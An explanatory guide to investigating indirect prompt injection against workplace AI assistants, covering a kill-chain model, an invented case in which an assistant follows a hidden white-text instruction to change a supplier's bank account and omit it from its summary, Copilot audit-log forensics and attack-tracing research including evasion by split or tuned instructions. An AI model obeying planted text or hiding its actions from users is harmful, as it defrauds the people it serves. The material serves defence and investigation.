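# Checking who wrote the content an AI assistant reads, and whether it was altered

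## Why the content an assistant reads is often where an attack begins

An AI assistant is a program built around a large language model, a system that continues the text it is given. Companies connect these assistants to email, calendars, shared documents, code and the web so that employees can get answers drawn from the company's own material. Anyone who can add text to that material can get it to the model, which may follow it as an instruction or repeat it as fact. Checking provenance and integrity means finding out where the material came from, who wrote it and whether anyone altered it, ideally before an assistant reads it, or otherwise after something has gone wrong.

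"Artifact" means any item an AI system reads, such as an email, a document, a calendar invite, a web page, a code file, a tool description, or a stored memory.

### How an assistant puts its context together

A language model's response depends on its training and on its context, the single body of text that the surrounding software gives it for each response. The model itself holds no copy of a company's current files.

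The software begins the context with the developer's standing instructions, then adds the user's request and usually the conversation so far. In the next step, retrieval, it searches a store of documents and copies the passages that best match the request into the context. Many assistants also have tools, which are programs the model can call to open a web page, look up a calendar or run a command. The software adds whatever a tool returns to the context and runs the model again on the longer text, sometimes many times before the user sees an answer. Some products also add notes saved from earlier conversations. Ingestion is the step where an artifact enters the assistant's index, memory or context.

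So a one-line request can be surrounded by pages of text that the user neither wrote nor saw. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how attackers exploit this in products such as Workspace with Gemini, Google's office suite with its assistant. They place instructions in the data or tools that the model uses to answer a query, and some of these attacks don't require the user to type anything.

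The model receives all of this as one sequence. A developer can put headings around the retrieved passages, but the headings are just more text, and a model trained to follow instructions can follow instructions wherever they occur. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, wrote in March 2026 that a key cause of the problem is that language models cannot distinguish instructions from data inside a single stream of context. Developers have trained newer models to rank some sources of instructions above others, which Unit 42 says reduces the known attacks "to some extent".

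In September 2022, the software developer Simon Willison named this weakness prompt injection, after SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, but no equally dependable fix exists for a model that takes in everything as one text. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the damage from a database attack mostly stays in the database, whereas a hijacked assistant can do whatever its permissions and tools allow.

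### Indirect prompt injection

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing to the assistant. In an indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft calls XPIA, the attacker hides instructions in an artifact such as a page or file, and the victim is the user whose assistant reads and follows them. Brodt and colleagues date this variant to 2023 and note that it scales easily, since one poisoned page or file can reach every user whose assistant retrieves it.

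Suppose Dana, who works in accounts at a furniture company, asks her AI assistant to prepare this month's supplier payments. The assistant retrieves a shared document containing a timber merchant's payment terms. Near the bottom, someone has added a sentence in white text on a white background, telling AI assistants to use a different bank account for this merchant and to leave the change out of any summary. The assistant does both. Dana sees a table with the right names and amounts, and approves it.

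The attacker did not need to hide the text in white lettering. Unit 42 found that 37.8% of the injections in its web data were in plain view, some of them in page footers that hardly anyone reads. The attack could also have worked without an instruction. If the attacker had just replaced the account number in the terms, the assistant would have copied the false number and the money would have gone to the same place, and a filter that looks for hostile instructions would have missed the change.

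### The stages of an attack, and where the artifact sits

Security analysts like to describe an intrusion as a kill chain, a sequence of steps the intruder has to get through, because a defender who breaks one step may stop the rest. In January 2026 Brodt and colleagues drew one up for attacks that enter through text given to a model. It has seven stages:

1. Initial access: the attacker's text gets into the assistant's context.
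2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model to do something that its training or its developer's instructions rule out. This is what people usually call jailbreaking.
3. Reconnaissance: the text makes the model take stock of the files, tools and accounts within reach.
4. Persistence: the text stays somewhere the assistant will read again.
5. Command and control: the assistant keeps fetching fresh instructions from a place the attacker controls.
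6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, applications or users.
7. Actions on objective: the assistant leaks the data, makes the payment or deletes the files.

The paper treats the boundaries between stages as loose. Attackers skip stages, merge them or run several at once, and many attacks don't need reconnaissance or command and control. To see how far real products were exposed, the paper counts the stages in each of 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026.

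| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 |

No case got to six. That makes 22 cases with four stages or more, and the authors' case-by-case listing adds up to 22 as well. Other figures are in circulation, because the current version of the paper still has "at least twenty-one" in its abstract and "at least fifteen" in its introduction. (Fifteen is the number for the last period alone.)

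The upward trend deserves some caution because the counts come from a selection of prominent cases. Most are demonstrations by security researchers, who have every reason to build something more elaborate than the last published attack. The counts are good evidence of what is possible against products in daily use, but a poor guide to how often criminals do it.

According to the paper's listing, the attack began with something the system read in 30 of the 36 cases: a web page, an email, a calendar invitation, a project ticket, an image, or a code repository. In four others, the attacker typed the text in directly, and in the remaining two, the text was inside a link.

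The content an assistant reads often turns up again at stage four. A poisoned document in a shared folder keeps working each time a search retrieves it, and an assistant that saves the attacker's text as a memory will carry it into later conversations without a search. Lateral movement then produces new artifacts. In Morris II, a worm that researchers demonstrated in March 2024, email assistants copied the hostile text into the messages they sent, so later victims received it in emails from earlier victims. An investigator who starts from one of those later emails has a real artifact but is still several steps from where the attack began.

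### What "first touchpoint" does and does not mean

The artifact is sometimes the first thing of the victim's that the attacker touches. An outsider can send a calendar invitation without earlier access to anything. In ForcedLeak, a 2025 attack on Salesforce's Agentforce that Brodt and colleagues include, the hostile text came in through a web form for sales enquiries.

The content an assistant reads is often not where an attack begins. In the invented payment case, the attacker could have started with an email that led a purchasing manager to type her password into a fake sign-in page. A week later, late on a Tuesday night, the attacker could then have used her account to add the hostile sentence to the terms document. Someone who investigates only the assistant will find the document but none of the earlier steps.

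In the kill chain, the initial access stage starts with whatever the attacker does to get the text in, such as compromising a website. Breaking into a web server is itself an attack that leaves its own traces, and it is over before any assistant reads the text. Attackers also target workplace accounts. Bitsight, which followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026, found an actor who used a browser-automation agent to breach a company's account on Notion, a shared-workspace product, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026). Anyone who controls such an account may be able to edit the pages that the company's assistant reads.

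Calling the artifact the "first touchpoint" is therefore safest if it means the earliest contact visible to someone looking at the assistant, which may not be the attacker's first. If Dana's company deletes the white sentence and closes the case, next month's payments will be correct, but the attacker will still be signed in.

### Four questions that people confuse

Once someone has found the document, the natural thing to ask is whether the company can trust it. That is really four questions.

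- Where did it come from? This is provenance, the record of an artifact's origin, of who created or changed it and of the systems it passed through.
- Has it changed? This is integrity, the property that an artifact has not changed since a known point.
- Who changed it? This is authorship attribution, which establishes the account behind a change and, if possible, the person.
- Is it true, and is it safe to put in front of an assistant?

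Answering the first three questions does not answer the fourth. Suppose a dishonest clerk at the timber merchant wrote the hostile sentence before the merchant sent the document. The document did come from the merchant, nobody has altered it since, and the company can name the clerk who wrote it, but the money still goes to the wrong account. Conversely, a colleague who corrects a spelling mistake in the terms has changed the file but done no harm, and an anonymous web page may be accurate in every line.

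An integrity check shows only whether an artifact has changed since a known point. If the attacker edited the artifact before anyone recorded its state, the check will keep passing with the hostile sentence in place. Web content is also difficult to check because it can change after the assistant reads it. In an October 2024 demonstration, ChatGPT repeatedly fetched new orders from pages on the code-hosting site GitHub that the attacker could rewrite at any time. Brodt and colleagues count this as the first demonstration to reach command and control through prompts alone. An investigator who visits such a page today may find something very different from what the assistant fetched last week.

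### An account is not a person

Authorship attribution usually identifies an account, but not who or what was using it. If a log records that the purchasing manager's account saved a change at 23:40, she may have made it herself, or it may have come from a thief with her password, a colleague who shares the login, or a script or AI assistant working under her permissions.

An attacker who takes over an email assistant can send messages from the victim's real account in the victim's own writing style, and Brodt and colleagues observe that the recipient has no way to tell them from genuine ones. The messages would pass every technical check on the sender, even though the account's owner didn't write them. To establish who was behind a message, an investigator needs evidence of how the account was signed in and from which device, and often needs to talk to its owner. Without that evidence, a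 report that "the purchasing manager changed the bank details" could accuse the attack's first victim.

### What is known of criminal use in 2026

Planted instructions are fairly easy to observe, at least on the public web. It is much harder to tell from outside whether any assistant obeyed them, and nearly all the evidence from 2026 is about the planting.

In April Google published a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that collects 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Its researchers searched for familiar injection phrases, had Gemini sort the hits and checked the results by hand. Most of the raw hits were articles about prompt injection. The genuine injections were largely pranks, guidance for AI summaries, search-engine promotion and attempts to keep AI crawlers away. A few were meant to steal data or wipe the reader's machine, but these were crude, and the more advanced methods that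 researchers had published in 2025 hardly appeared. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The scan missed most social media and injections with unusual wording. It also didn't cover private email or company documents, which make up much of what a workplace assistant reads, because the archive contains only public pages.

The security company Forcepoint reported on its own hunt in the same week. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. However, Forcepoint did find a page with a fully specified PayPal transaction meant for agents that can make payments. It also found the same templates on several domains, which it interpreted as a sign of organised tooling.

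Unit 42 described a dozen cases from live websites. In its wider data, the most common aim was to make an assistant produce irrelevant output (28.6% of injections), while 14.2% tried to destroy data. One scam page for "military glasses" contained 24 injection attempts, all meant to get it past AI systems that review advertisements. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against a deployed ad checker. It graded severity by what the attackers wanted because it had little information about which attacks had worked.

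Zscaler, another security company, came closest to documenting a real payment by a deceived agent. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes an observed attack in which a site posed as the download page for a Python library and carried hidden instructions for AI agents to pay a small "license fee" in cryptocurrency. The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none matched the fee, so nothing links them to a deceived agent. Zscaler then demonstrated that the scam could work by testing 26 models in a sandbox, where four of them paid.

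Criminals are discussing indirect prompt injection and trying to sell it. Help Net Security reports that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol (MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools) rose by 67% in six months on the forums Bitsight followed, although that figure combines three topics and measures only discussion. In July, the email security company Proofpoint found injection tools on sale and described them as still experimental. Underhill (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that services producing malicious emails and PDF files start at about $150 a month, and that Proofpoint had not established that exploitation was widespread.

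The numbers for malicious add-ons are firmer. A skill is a small component that gives an agent a new ability, and public repositories hold hundreds of thousands of them. The security company ESET examined 900,000, and the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000 in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories*. Malicious skills can override the user's instructions and, like other malware, steal data or install more malware. A campaign known as FakeGit published roughly 7,600 fraudulent code repositories, more than 800 of which posed as skills or MCP servers, Help Net Security reports. Each of these is also an artifact that somebody wrote and published under an account, and the people who installed it mostly had a name and a description to judge it by.

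## Finding and preserving what the assistant read

An investigation usually starts with a complaint about something the assistant did, before anyone suspects a particular file. In the invented payment case, suppose Dana made her request at 09:15 on a Thursday. A week later the timber merchant phones to ask where its money is. Someone in accounts notices that the bank details don't match and remembers that Dana's assistant prepared the payments.

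The investigator should first ask Dana when she made the request, in which application, what she typed and what came back. Rough answers will do, because the logs can usually supply the exact time and application. At this stage, nobody should correct or delete the terms document, because a correction buries the version that matters under a new one and a deletion may destroy it. Nobody should ask the assistant the same question again either. A second request may draw on different documents from the first, and an assistant that can act on its own may repeat the damage. Rerunning the assistant with items removed is a good test later, in a controlled setting.

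### The Copilot interaction record

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, is a good example because Microsoft documents the fields of its log. If a company has auditing switched on, Copilot interactions generate audit records without further setup. An administrator can find them in Purview, Microsoft's compliance portal, by searching the audit log for the operation name CopilotInteraction.

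These are the fields that matter most here. The last column continues the invented case.

| Field | What it records | Dana's record |
|---|---|---|
| User | The account that used Copilot | Dana |
| Time | When the interaction took place | Thursday, 09:15 |
| AppHost | The application in which it took place | BizChat, the general Copilot chat |
| AccessedResources: ID | A unique identifier for the file, email or message | The terms document's file ID |
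| AccessedResources: SiteUrl | The address of the resource | A link into the purchasing folder |
| AccessedResources: ListItemUniqueId | The item's identifier in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service | A long string of characters |
| AccessedResources: Action | What Copilot did with it, such as read, create or modify | Read |
| AccessedResources: Status | Whether that action succeeded | Success |
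| AccessedResources: XPIADetected | Whether Microsoft's software detected an indirect prompt injection in this resource | False |
| Messages: JailbreakDetected | Whether it detected a jailbreak attempt in the user's prompt | False |

AccessedResources has one entry for each file, email or other item, and gives the investigator an initial list of what the assistant read. The entries also include a readable file name, but two files can share a name and anyone can rename one, so the identifiers are what to copy down. An entry whose Status is a failure is for an item Copilot tried to use and couldn't. An entry whose Action is "create" or "modify" is for an item Copilot wrote, which may need examining because it could carry the attack.

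Two other fields can add to the list. Contexts identifies where the user was, so if Dana had asked from inside Word, it would give the document she had open. AISystemPlugin lists the plugins enabled for the interaction. The value BingWebSearch means that Copilot used the public web, but that value alone doesn't identify the pages.

Microsoft's list of common fields has no entry for a file's version, its hash or the passage Copilot took from it. An investigator can therefore learn from the record that Copilot read the terms document on Thursday morning, but has to work out separately what the document contained then.

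### The user in the record is the person who asked

Dana's record names Dana as the user. It doesn't identify the person who planted the hostile sentence or the purchasing manager whose account the attacker used. A hurried reader could easily mistake Dana for the attacker, because the record shows Dana's name alongside a detected attack. Microsoft's reference for the Copilot log table includes a column for the client's IP address, but in this case that would be the address from which Dana used Copilot. Finding out who planted the sentence requires file-edit and sign-in logs.

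The person whose name is on an interaction may not have asked anything, because some interactions start automatically. Practical 365's *Copilot Usage Data Isn’t Sufficiently Granular, but the aiInteractionHistory API Might Help* examined one user's interactions over 30 days in late 2024 and counted 338 of 1,047 as automatic, such as the summary that Copilot in Word produces when someone opens a document. The proportion may be different for others, since this was one heavy user. An investigator who finds an interaction under someone's name should check whether that person typed anything before asking them to explain it.

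### What the two flags establish

XPIADetected applies to a resource and JailbreakDetected to a prompt. According to Microsoft, both record the results of classifiers, programs that here label text as hostile or not. When XPIADetected is true, a classifier labeled a file as containing planted instructions, and the record includes a reference to the file. When JailbreakDetected is true, a classifier labeled the user's own prompt as an attempt to get around the rules. That label doesn't establish the user's intent, since someone could paste in a hostile email without having read it properly.

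A flag of "true" is a good lead, but "false" establishes very little, because Copilot also acts on the same detection. Microsoft says that once Copilot detects an attack, it blocks the malicious prompt or ignores the instructions in the file. If that works as described, the flagged records are mostly failed attempts, and a successful attack is more likely to be one the classifier missed. The record of a missed attack would look like Dana's, with "false" in both places.

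The flags also cover less than their names suggest. XPIADetected can't catch a false account number that comes without an instruction. Microsoft's field list defines XPIADetected for any resource that Copilot accesses, but its announcement of the feature in Defender, its security suite, describes only SharePoint files. An XPIADetected value of "false" for an email therefore doesn't establish that the email is safe.

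### Where to get the words themselves

The audit record contains metadata about the interaction, but not the conversation itself. Microsoft's June 2026 playbook for investigators, as quoted by the trade publication TechInformed, says, "Audit logs do not store full prompt and response text." The full text is also missing from CloudAppEvents, the table in Defender where security analysts usually search these records. *Investigating M365 Copilot Activity with Sentinel & Defender XDR* (Lepakshi, 2025) lists this among the table's known gaps and adds that the table stays empty unless the company has connected the relevant service.

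The text is in other parts of Purview. Activity Explorer, in Data Security Posture Management for AI, can display prompts and responses to people with the right permissions. The text is also available through eDiscovery, the tool that companies use to collect documents for legal cases. Splunk's *Detection* describes how to export it by creating a case, adding the user accounts or dates, searching for Copilot interactions, and downloading a package with the prompt text, sender and time. Microsoft also offers a programming interface, aiInteractionHistory, which returns prompts, responses and the resources Copilot used. When Practical 365 tried it in late 2024, it was slow and returned nothing for a user who no longer had a Copilot licence. Taking away Dana's licence as a precaution could therefore have cut off one source of evidence.

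Microsoft keeps another copy in the user's mailbox, among its compliance records of Copilot interactions. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) examined some of these records and found the list of files Copilot had consulted stored with the interaction. An investigator can compare this list with AccessedResources, and any file that appears in only one deserves a closer look.

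Activity Explorer sometimes shows an event without its text. Bertram (2026), in *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer*, recommends sending a harmless test prompt, then checking whether auditing is on, whether a collection policy keeps the content, whether the investigator's own account may read it, and whether Microsoft documents the gap as normal. For example, Activity Explorer doesn't display prompts or responses for users without an Exchange Online mailbox. The permission check matters most for drawing correct conclusions, because text that an investigator isn't allowed to see looks much like text that nobody kept.

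### Scope, context, signal

Microsoft published two playbooks for this work in 2026. The first, published in March, has five steps: find out which AI tools people use, monitor prompts, restrict access, investigate and respond, and keep watching. Its example is a finance analyst whose summarising tool follows instructions contained in a link. Only one step covers the investigation, and most of the steps prepare a company for an incident or limit the next one.

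The June playbook, *See What Happened*, deals with the investigation. Microsoft describes its order as scope, context, signal:

1. Scope: establish who used the AI system, when, and which services were involved.
2. Context: establish what the system accessed, what data it may have exposed, and whether that fits the expected behaviour.
3. Signal: only then weigh the alerts, such as a detected injection, unusual usage or exposed credentials, against the chain of activity.

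In Dana's case, scope gives her Copilot records from Thursday morning, and context gives, say, three items: a spreadsheet of invoices, an email from the warehouse and the terms document. Both flags under signals are false, so an investigator who had started by searching for records with XPIADetected set to true would have missed the case.

Investigators can also use the context step to look beyond Dana. TechInformed reports that the playbook uses the listed resources to work out the "blast radius" of an interaction, meaning how much data it touched. Searching everyone's records for the terms document's ListItemUniqueId would show which other people's assistants read it, and some of those people may have approved payments as well.

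The playbook's warnings about false signals mostly concern the third step. A JailbreakDetected value of true suggests a possible attack but doesn't confirm one. More than 50 Copilot events from one user in an hour is an outlier worth checking, but enthusiastic users, automated workflows and testing can all produce it. These warnings sensibly guard against accusing people too quickly. They do less to stop investigators from closing a case because no alert fired. Following the steps in order is better protection against that mistake.

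The full method takes some preparation. TechInformed lists four Microsoft products among the playbook's licensing requirements, including Sentinel, which collects and correlates logs. Setup also requires high-level administrator rights. A small firm can still search its Copilot records in Purview and follow the same order by hand.

### Preserving the artifacts

By now the investigator has a list of three items. All three could still be changed or deleted, because people are still working in the shared folder and the attacker may still have access. *Control 1.7*, a troubleshooting guide to audit logging, puts preserving evidence before any repair and allows one hour for it in the most serious logging failures. The steps below apply to all three items, including any that look harmless, because nobody has yet shown which of them changed the assistant's behaviour.

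1. **Fix the time of the read.** Export the interaction record, with its record ID, and note the time zone. Cloud logs commonly use Coordinated Universal Time while people remember local time, and an hour's error can point to the wrong version of a file.

2. **Export the version in force at that time.** For the terms document, that is the last version saved before 09:15 on Thursday. If a colleague tidied the document on Friday, today's version may be harmless. An assistant may also search an index built some time before the request, so the passage it used could come from an older version. Exporting the versions on either side costs little and covers that possibility.

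3. **Keep the original bytes and the text extracted for the model.** The original file holds everything, including formatting, comments and properties. The extracted text is the plain wording that software pulls out of the file so that a model can read it. A company that runs its own assistant may be able to save this from its index. Copilot's documented audit fields don't include it, so the investigator may have to extract the text with another tool, in which case the notes should name the tool and call the result a reconstruction.

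4. **Hash both.** A hash is a short value computed from a file that, in practice, changes whenever the file changes. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters, and altering one letter of the document gives a completely different result. The original and the extracted text are separate files and need separate hashes. Keep the hashes somewhere else, because anyone who can replace a file and the hash beside it can make the two match.

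5. **Record who handled them.** Write down who exported each item, from which account, when, with what tool, where the copy went and who has opened it since. Work on duplicates and leave the first copy alone. Redmond (2026), in *New Audit Events Capture User Access to Purview Solutions*, describes two audit events that track who opens the tools in Purview, which can support this record on Microsoft's side. They are no substitute for a written log once a copy has left Purview.

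A hash computed a week after Dana's request can't show that the copy is the version Copilot read. Establishing that depends on the first two steps.

The investigator also has to keep the evidence folder where the assistant can't read it. If the investigator saves the terms document to an ordinary shared folder, the company's assistant may retrieve it, including the hostile sentence, for the next person who asks about timber payments. Pasting the sentence into case notes that an AI tool summarises carries the same risk.

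Lawyers should know about the collection early. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros relays the law firm Redgrave's point that if records show Copilot accessed particular files for a user, the other side in a lawsuit could demand those files as potentially relevant.

### Why a screenshot is not enough

People often take only a quick screenshot of the suspicious document, but this misses text that is hidden on screen and still readable by a program, such as comments, collapsed sections and white lettering. A screenshot of the terms document would show correct-looking payment terms and a blank space near the bottom. The white sentence there would be invisible, as it was to Dana. Text extraction usually discards text colour, so the model would receive that sentence as ordinary text.

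A screenshot also doesn't contain the file's identifier, earlier versions or original bytes. Hashing the screenshot only helps detect later changes to the screenshot, not to the file. Screenshots are still useful for recording the assistant's answer, which Dana may see before anyone can export the official copy. They also help show a non-specialist what she saw when she approved the payment.

### Gaps in the logs

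The first problem is that records expire. Microsoft keeps interaction logs for 180 days for AI applications made by other companies. The retention period for Copilot's own records can depend on a company's licences and settings, and *Control 1.7* lists a licence shortfall that silently puts them on default retention among the most severe faults. A company that discovers the false payment at its annual audit may find that the record of the request is gone.

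Outside tools may leave no record. Logging for non-Microsoft AI applications is a paid extra in Purview, and a company has to switch it on. If Dana had pasted the terms into a chatbot on her own, her employer might have no list of what it read. The March playbook's example has the same problem, because the company never approved the analyst's summarising tool. Defender can detect that people use such a tool, but this doesn't show what text the tool took in. Plugins inside Copilot pose a milder version of the problem, because the documented fields give a plugin's name, identifier and version but not what it returned.

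File references can also be missing from records that do exist. In August 2025 Microsoft fixed a fault that had let Copilot use a file without naming it in the audit record. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros tested the fix and found the files listed. In records from before the fix, a file's absence is weak evidence that Copilot didn't read it.

Agents that companies build for themselves add two more gaps. TechInformed reports that the June playbook flags agents that people can use without signing in, because their activity may be hard to tie to a named user. Changes to the agents may also go unrecorded, so an empty change history is weak evidence that nobody reconfigured an agent. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, failed to log certain administrative changes to sharing, authentication, logging and publication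 for about four weeks in August and September 2025. Microsoft had fixed this by 5 October, but Datadog reported in March 2026 that two of the four kinds of change were again being logged inconsistently.

### Other platforms

Copilot's field names and defaults don't apply to other assistants. For Gemini in Google Workspace, an administrator can adapt Bertram's test before an incident by asking the assistant a harmless question about a known document, then checking whether the logs identify the document, whether they include the question and answer, and how long the logs are kept.

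Amazon Bedrock, a service companies use to build their own AI applications, also logs events separately from their content. AWS's *Methodology for incident response on generative AI workloads* explains that CloudTrail, Amazon's activity log, records that someone called a model. Prompts and responses are available only if the company has turned on a separate model invocation log, which is off by default. With that log on, an investigator may be better placed than with Copilot, because it captures the full request to the model, including any retrieved passages the application included. AWS recommends turning it on but accepts that some companies won't, because the log keeps any sensitive information users type into prompts.

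In AWS's example incident, the company had left Bedrock's invocation logging off, so the responders could not recover the intruder's prompts or the model's responses. An intruder with enough access can also turn logging off. CloudTrail records changes to the logging configuration, so an investigator who finds no prompts should check there for when logging stopped.

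## Establishing which item changed the assistant's behaviour

Dana's assistant read only three items, so someone could check them by eye. An assistant that searches mail and shared folders may read dozens for one request, and the log lists a harmless newsletter the same way as the document that caused the damage. Influence tracing means finding which item in the context caused the assistant's behaviour.

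Asking the assistant which document it followed is the quickest method, but the answer is unreliable. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) warns that a hijacked model can invent a justification for what it did. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) had a small model cite the passages behind its answers after an attack, and only 21% to 25% of the cited passages contained the planted instruction. Removing items to see whether the behaviour stops is a better method.

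### Measuring influence by removal

The influence of an item is the probability of the unwanted action with the full context, minus its probability with that item removed:

*Influence of item i = P(action | full context) − P(action | full context without item i)*

A result near 1 means the action depends almost entirely on the item, while a result near 0 means removing this item alone makes no difference.

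The formula uses probabilities because a language model's output is usually partly random, so the same context can produce the action in one run but not the next. An investigator estimates each probability by rerunning the request many times on a copy of the system, where the tools return recorded answers instead of actually sending or paying anything.

Suppose a sales assistant, asked to summarise the week's complaints, reads eight items and then emails the customer list to an outside address. An investigator reruns the request 20 times with all eight items, and the assistant tries to send the list in 17 of the runs. She then leaves out one item at a time, with 20 reruns for each. Without item five, the assistant tries to send the list in only 1 run of 20. The influence of item five is therefore 17/20 − 1/20 = 0.80. The whole test takes 180 runs.

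Twenty runs give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for 17 out of 20 is about 62% to 97%, and for 1 out of 20 it is about 0% to 25%. These ranges are far apart, so item five clearly matters. Suppose removing item two gives 15 out of 20. Its influence appears to be 0.10, but two sets of 20 runs under identical conditions would differ by two or more about half the time. Without more runs, this result is very weak evidence that item two matters.

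An item can strongly influence the assistant without being malicious. In Dana's case, removing the invoice spreadsheet would also stop the false payment, because the assistant would have nothing to pay. Replacing an item is often more informative than removing it. If the investigator replaces the terms document with the version from before the late-night edit, and the money then goes to the right account, the edit caused the change.

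### How two copies hide each other

Suppose the attacker had put the same instruction in items five and seven. Removing item five now changes nothing, because the assistant still reads the instruction in item seven, and the reverse is also true. Both items get an influence of about zero. Removing items in groups exposes them:

| Items left out | Runs with the action, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 17 |
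| Five | 17 |
| Seven | 16 |
| One to four | 17 |
| Five to eight | 1 |
| Six, seven and eight (five put back) | 17 |
| Five, seven and eight (six put back) | 1 |
| Five, six and eight (seven put back) | 16 |
| Five, six and seven (eight put back) | 1 |

Leaving out items five to eight stops the action, so the cause is among them. The investigator then puts each of them back by itself, and the action returns with item five and again with item seven. If the copies had been in items three and seven, leaving out either half would have changed nothing. She would then have had to leave out all eight and put each one back by itself.

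Wang and colleagues planted the same instruction five times in long texts to measure how badly copies can mislead a search for it. When they searched by removing one passage at a time, only 17% to 21% of the passages they picked out contained the instruction. The figure was 94% to 98% when they tested each passage by itself.

Testing each passage alone has the opposite weakness. If an attacker splits an instruction between two documents, neither half triggers the action alone, but removing either half stops it. An investigator who doesn't know which trick the attacker used should therefore try both testing each passage alone and removing each one in turn.

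Trying every combination soon becomes impractical. Fifty items make 1,225 pairs, and testing each pair 20 times takes 24,500 runs. *TracLLM* (2025) reduces the work by discarding parts of the context as it searches, but it still took about six to eleven minutes per answer in Wang and colleagues' tests on long texts.

### Tracing what the model attended to

AttnTrace avoids most of this rerunning by using a model's attention weights. As a model generates each token (a word or part of a word), it assigns every earlier token a weight that determines how much that token contributes to the next step. AttnTrace splits the context into passages of, for example, 100 words and gives them to a model together with the answer under investigation. It then ranks the passages by how much attention weight they receive from the answer's tokens.

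Averaging attention over all the tokens in a passage works poorly, for two reasons. Most tokens carry little useful signal, so AttnTrace counts only the five with the most attention. The model also divides its attention among copies of a passage, so each copy scores lower. AttnTrace therefore scores 30 random selections, each containing 40% of the passages, and averages the results. Many selections contain only one or two of the copies, which then score higher.

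In the test with five copies, 96% to 99% of the five passages AttnTrace named contained planted text. It found 78% to 85% of all the affected passages. It had little chance of finding them all, because it named only five passages and some copies ran across two. AttnTrace also worked on false statements that contained no instruction, which matters for cases like a swapped account number. For these, 89% to 96% of the passages it named were ones the attacker had planted.

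An investigator usually can't see the attention weights of a commercial model. Wang and colleagues got around this by giving a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, the same context and the commercial model's answer. With answers from GPT-5, the small model found 92% of the planted passages when there were three copies of an instruction.

AttnTrace was also tested against an attacker who knows the method and tunes the planted text to attract little attention. It still found the text in every successful attack. But this attacker reduced the average attention across the whole text, while AttnTrace scores only the top five tokens, so an attack aimed at those tokens might be harder to trace. Splitting an instruction into four pieces was more effective, with AttnTrace finding 77% to 87% of the pieces.

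Deleting the planted passages found in the context may not remove them all from a retrieval store, because the context contains only the passages that ranked highest for one question. If an attacker planted ten passages and the search returned five, the other five can appear once those are deleted. An investigator has to repeat the search after each deletion until it returns no planted passages. RAGForensics, a method for tracing poisoned passages in such stores, judges each passage independently. Wang and colleagues found it comparable to AttnTrace on standard attacks but poor against instructions split across passages, where no single passage is enough to produce the answer.

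### Testing a tool call before it runs

Agents do most of their damage through tool calls, so some methods test the call instead of the final answer. AttriGuard and AgentSentry run this test while the agent is working, to block attacks, but an investigator needs the same test. Both weaken or clean the outside text instead of deleting it, so the agent keeps the facts it needs for the task.

AttriGuard works in four steps:

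1. The agent proposes a tool call, such as sending an email.
2. AttriGuard uses a language model to rewrite the outside text. The rewriting turns code-like structures into plain sentences, changes "you should" into a report of what the text states, and weakens claims that an action is necessary.
3. AttriGuard reruns the agent on the rewritten text. It keeps all the agent's earlier actions the same, so that any difference most likely comes from the rewriting.
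4. If the same call appears again, the agent carries it out. If the tool is the same but the details differ, another language model judges whether the call still fits the user's request. If the call has disappeared, AttriGuard blocks it.

He and colleagues define a "control effect" that closely resembles the influence formula. It is the difference between the call's log probability in the real context and its log probability in a context where outside text can inform the agent but not steer it. Commercial models don't expose these probabilities, so AttriGuard only checks whether the agent makes the call again in one rerun.

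They tested it mainly on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks with planted instructions. None of the attacks based on fixed templates succeeded, and the agent completed about 3% fewer ordinary tasks. An attacker who knew exactly how the defence worked and could keep refining the text succeeded 6.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 29.5% to 82% when the other defences in that test were used.

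*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) runs its test each time a tool returns something. It first replaces the user's request with a fixed probe, which has the model report any outside text meant to control it. It then deletes the reported text and reruns the agent with the user's real request. If the pending action disappears, the deleted text probably caused it. It also runs the probe on the cleaned text to check that the deletion removed the attacker's action too.

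One AgentSentry example shows why the timing of the test matters. A user asked an agent to create a lunch event, and the description of a calendar entry told the agent to forward the user's unread email and delete the evidence. The agent first looked up a contact and created the event, and it still proposed both actions when AgentSentry removed the planted text. It then proposed reading the unread email, but no longer did so when the planted text was removed. An investigator who tested only the earlier actions would have concluded that the calendar entry was harmless.

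With AgentSentry, no attack succeeded in 949 AgentDojo cases on each of three models, although that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.39%. AgentSentry also intervened in 2% to 5% of harmless tasks. To test it against attackers who know the method, Zhang and colleagues built 36 modified attacks. Of these, 19 worked on an undefended agent, and AgentSentry stopped 17 of those.

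The same team also tested AttriGuard and got worse results than its developers had published. On average, between 1.5% and 7.3% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model, and AttriGuard interfered with 21% to 26% of harmless tasks. The two evaluations used different models, He and colleagues had excluded 62 cases that they considered outside the method's purpose, and Zhang and colleagues were comparing a rival with their own system. Even so, the gap is a good reason to be cautious when developers report that no attacks succeeded against their own method, as AgentSentry's did.

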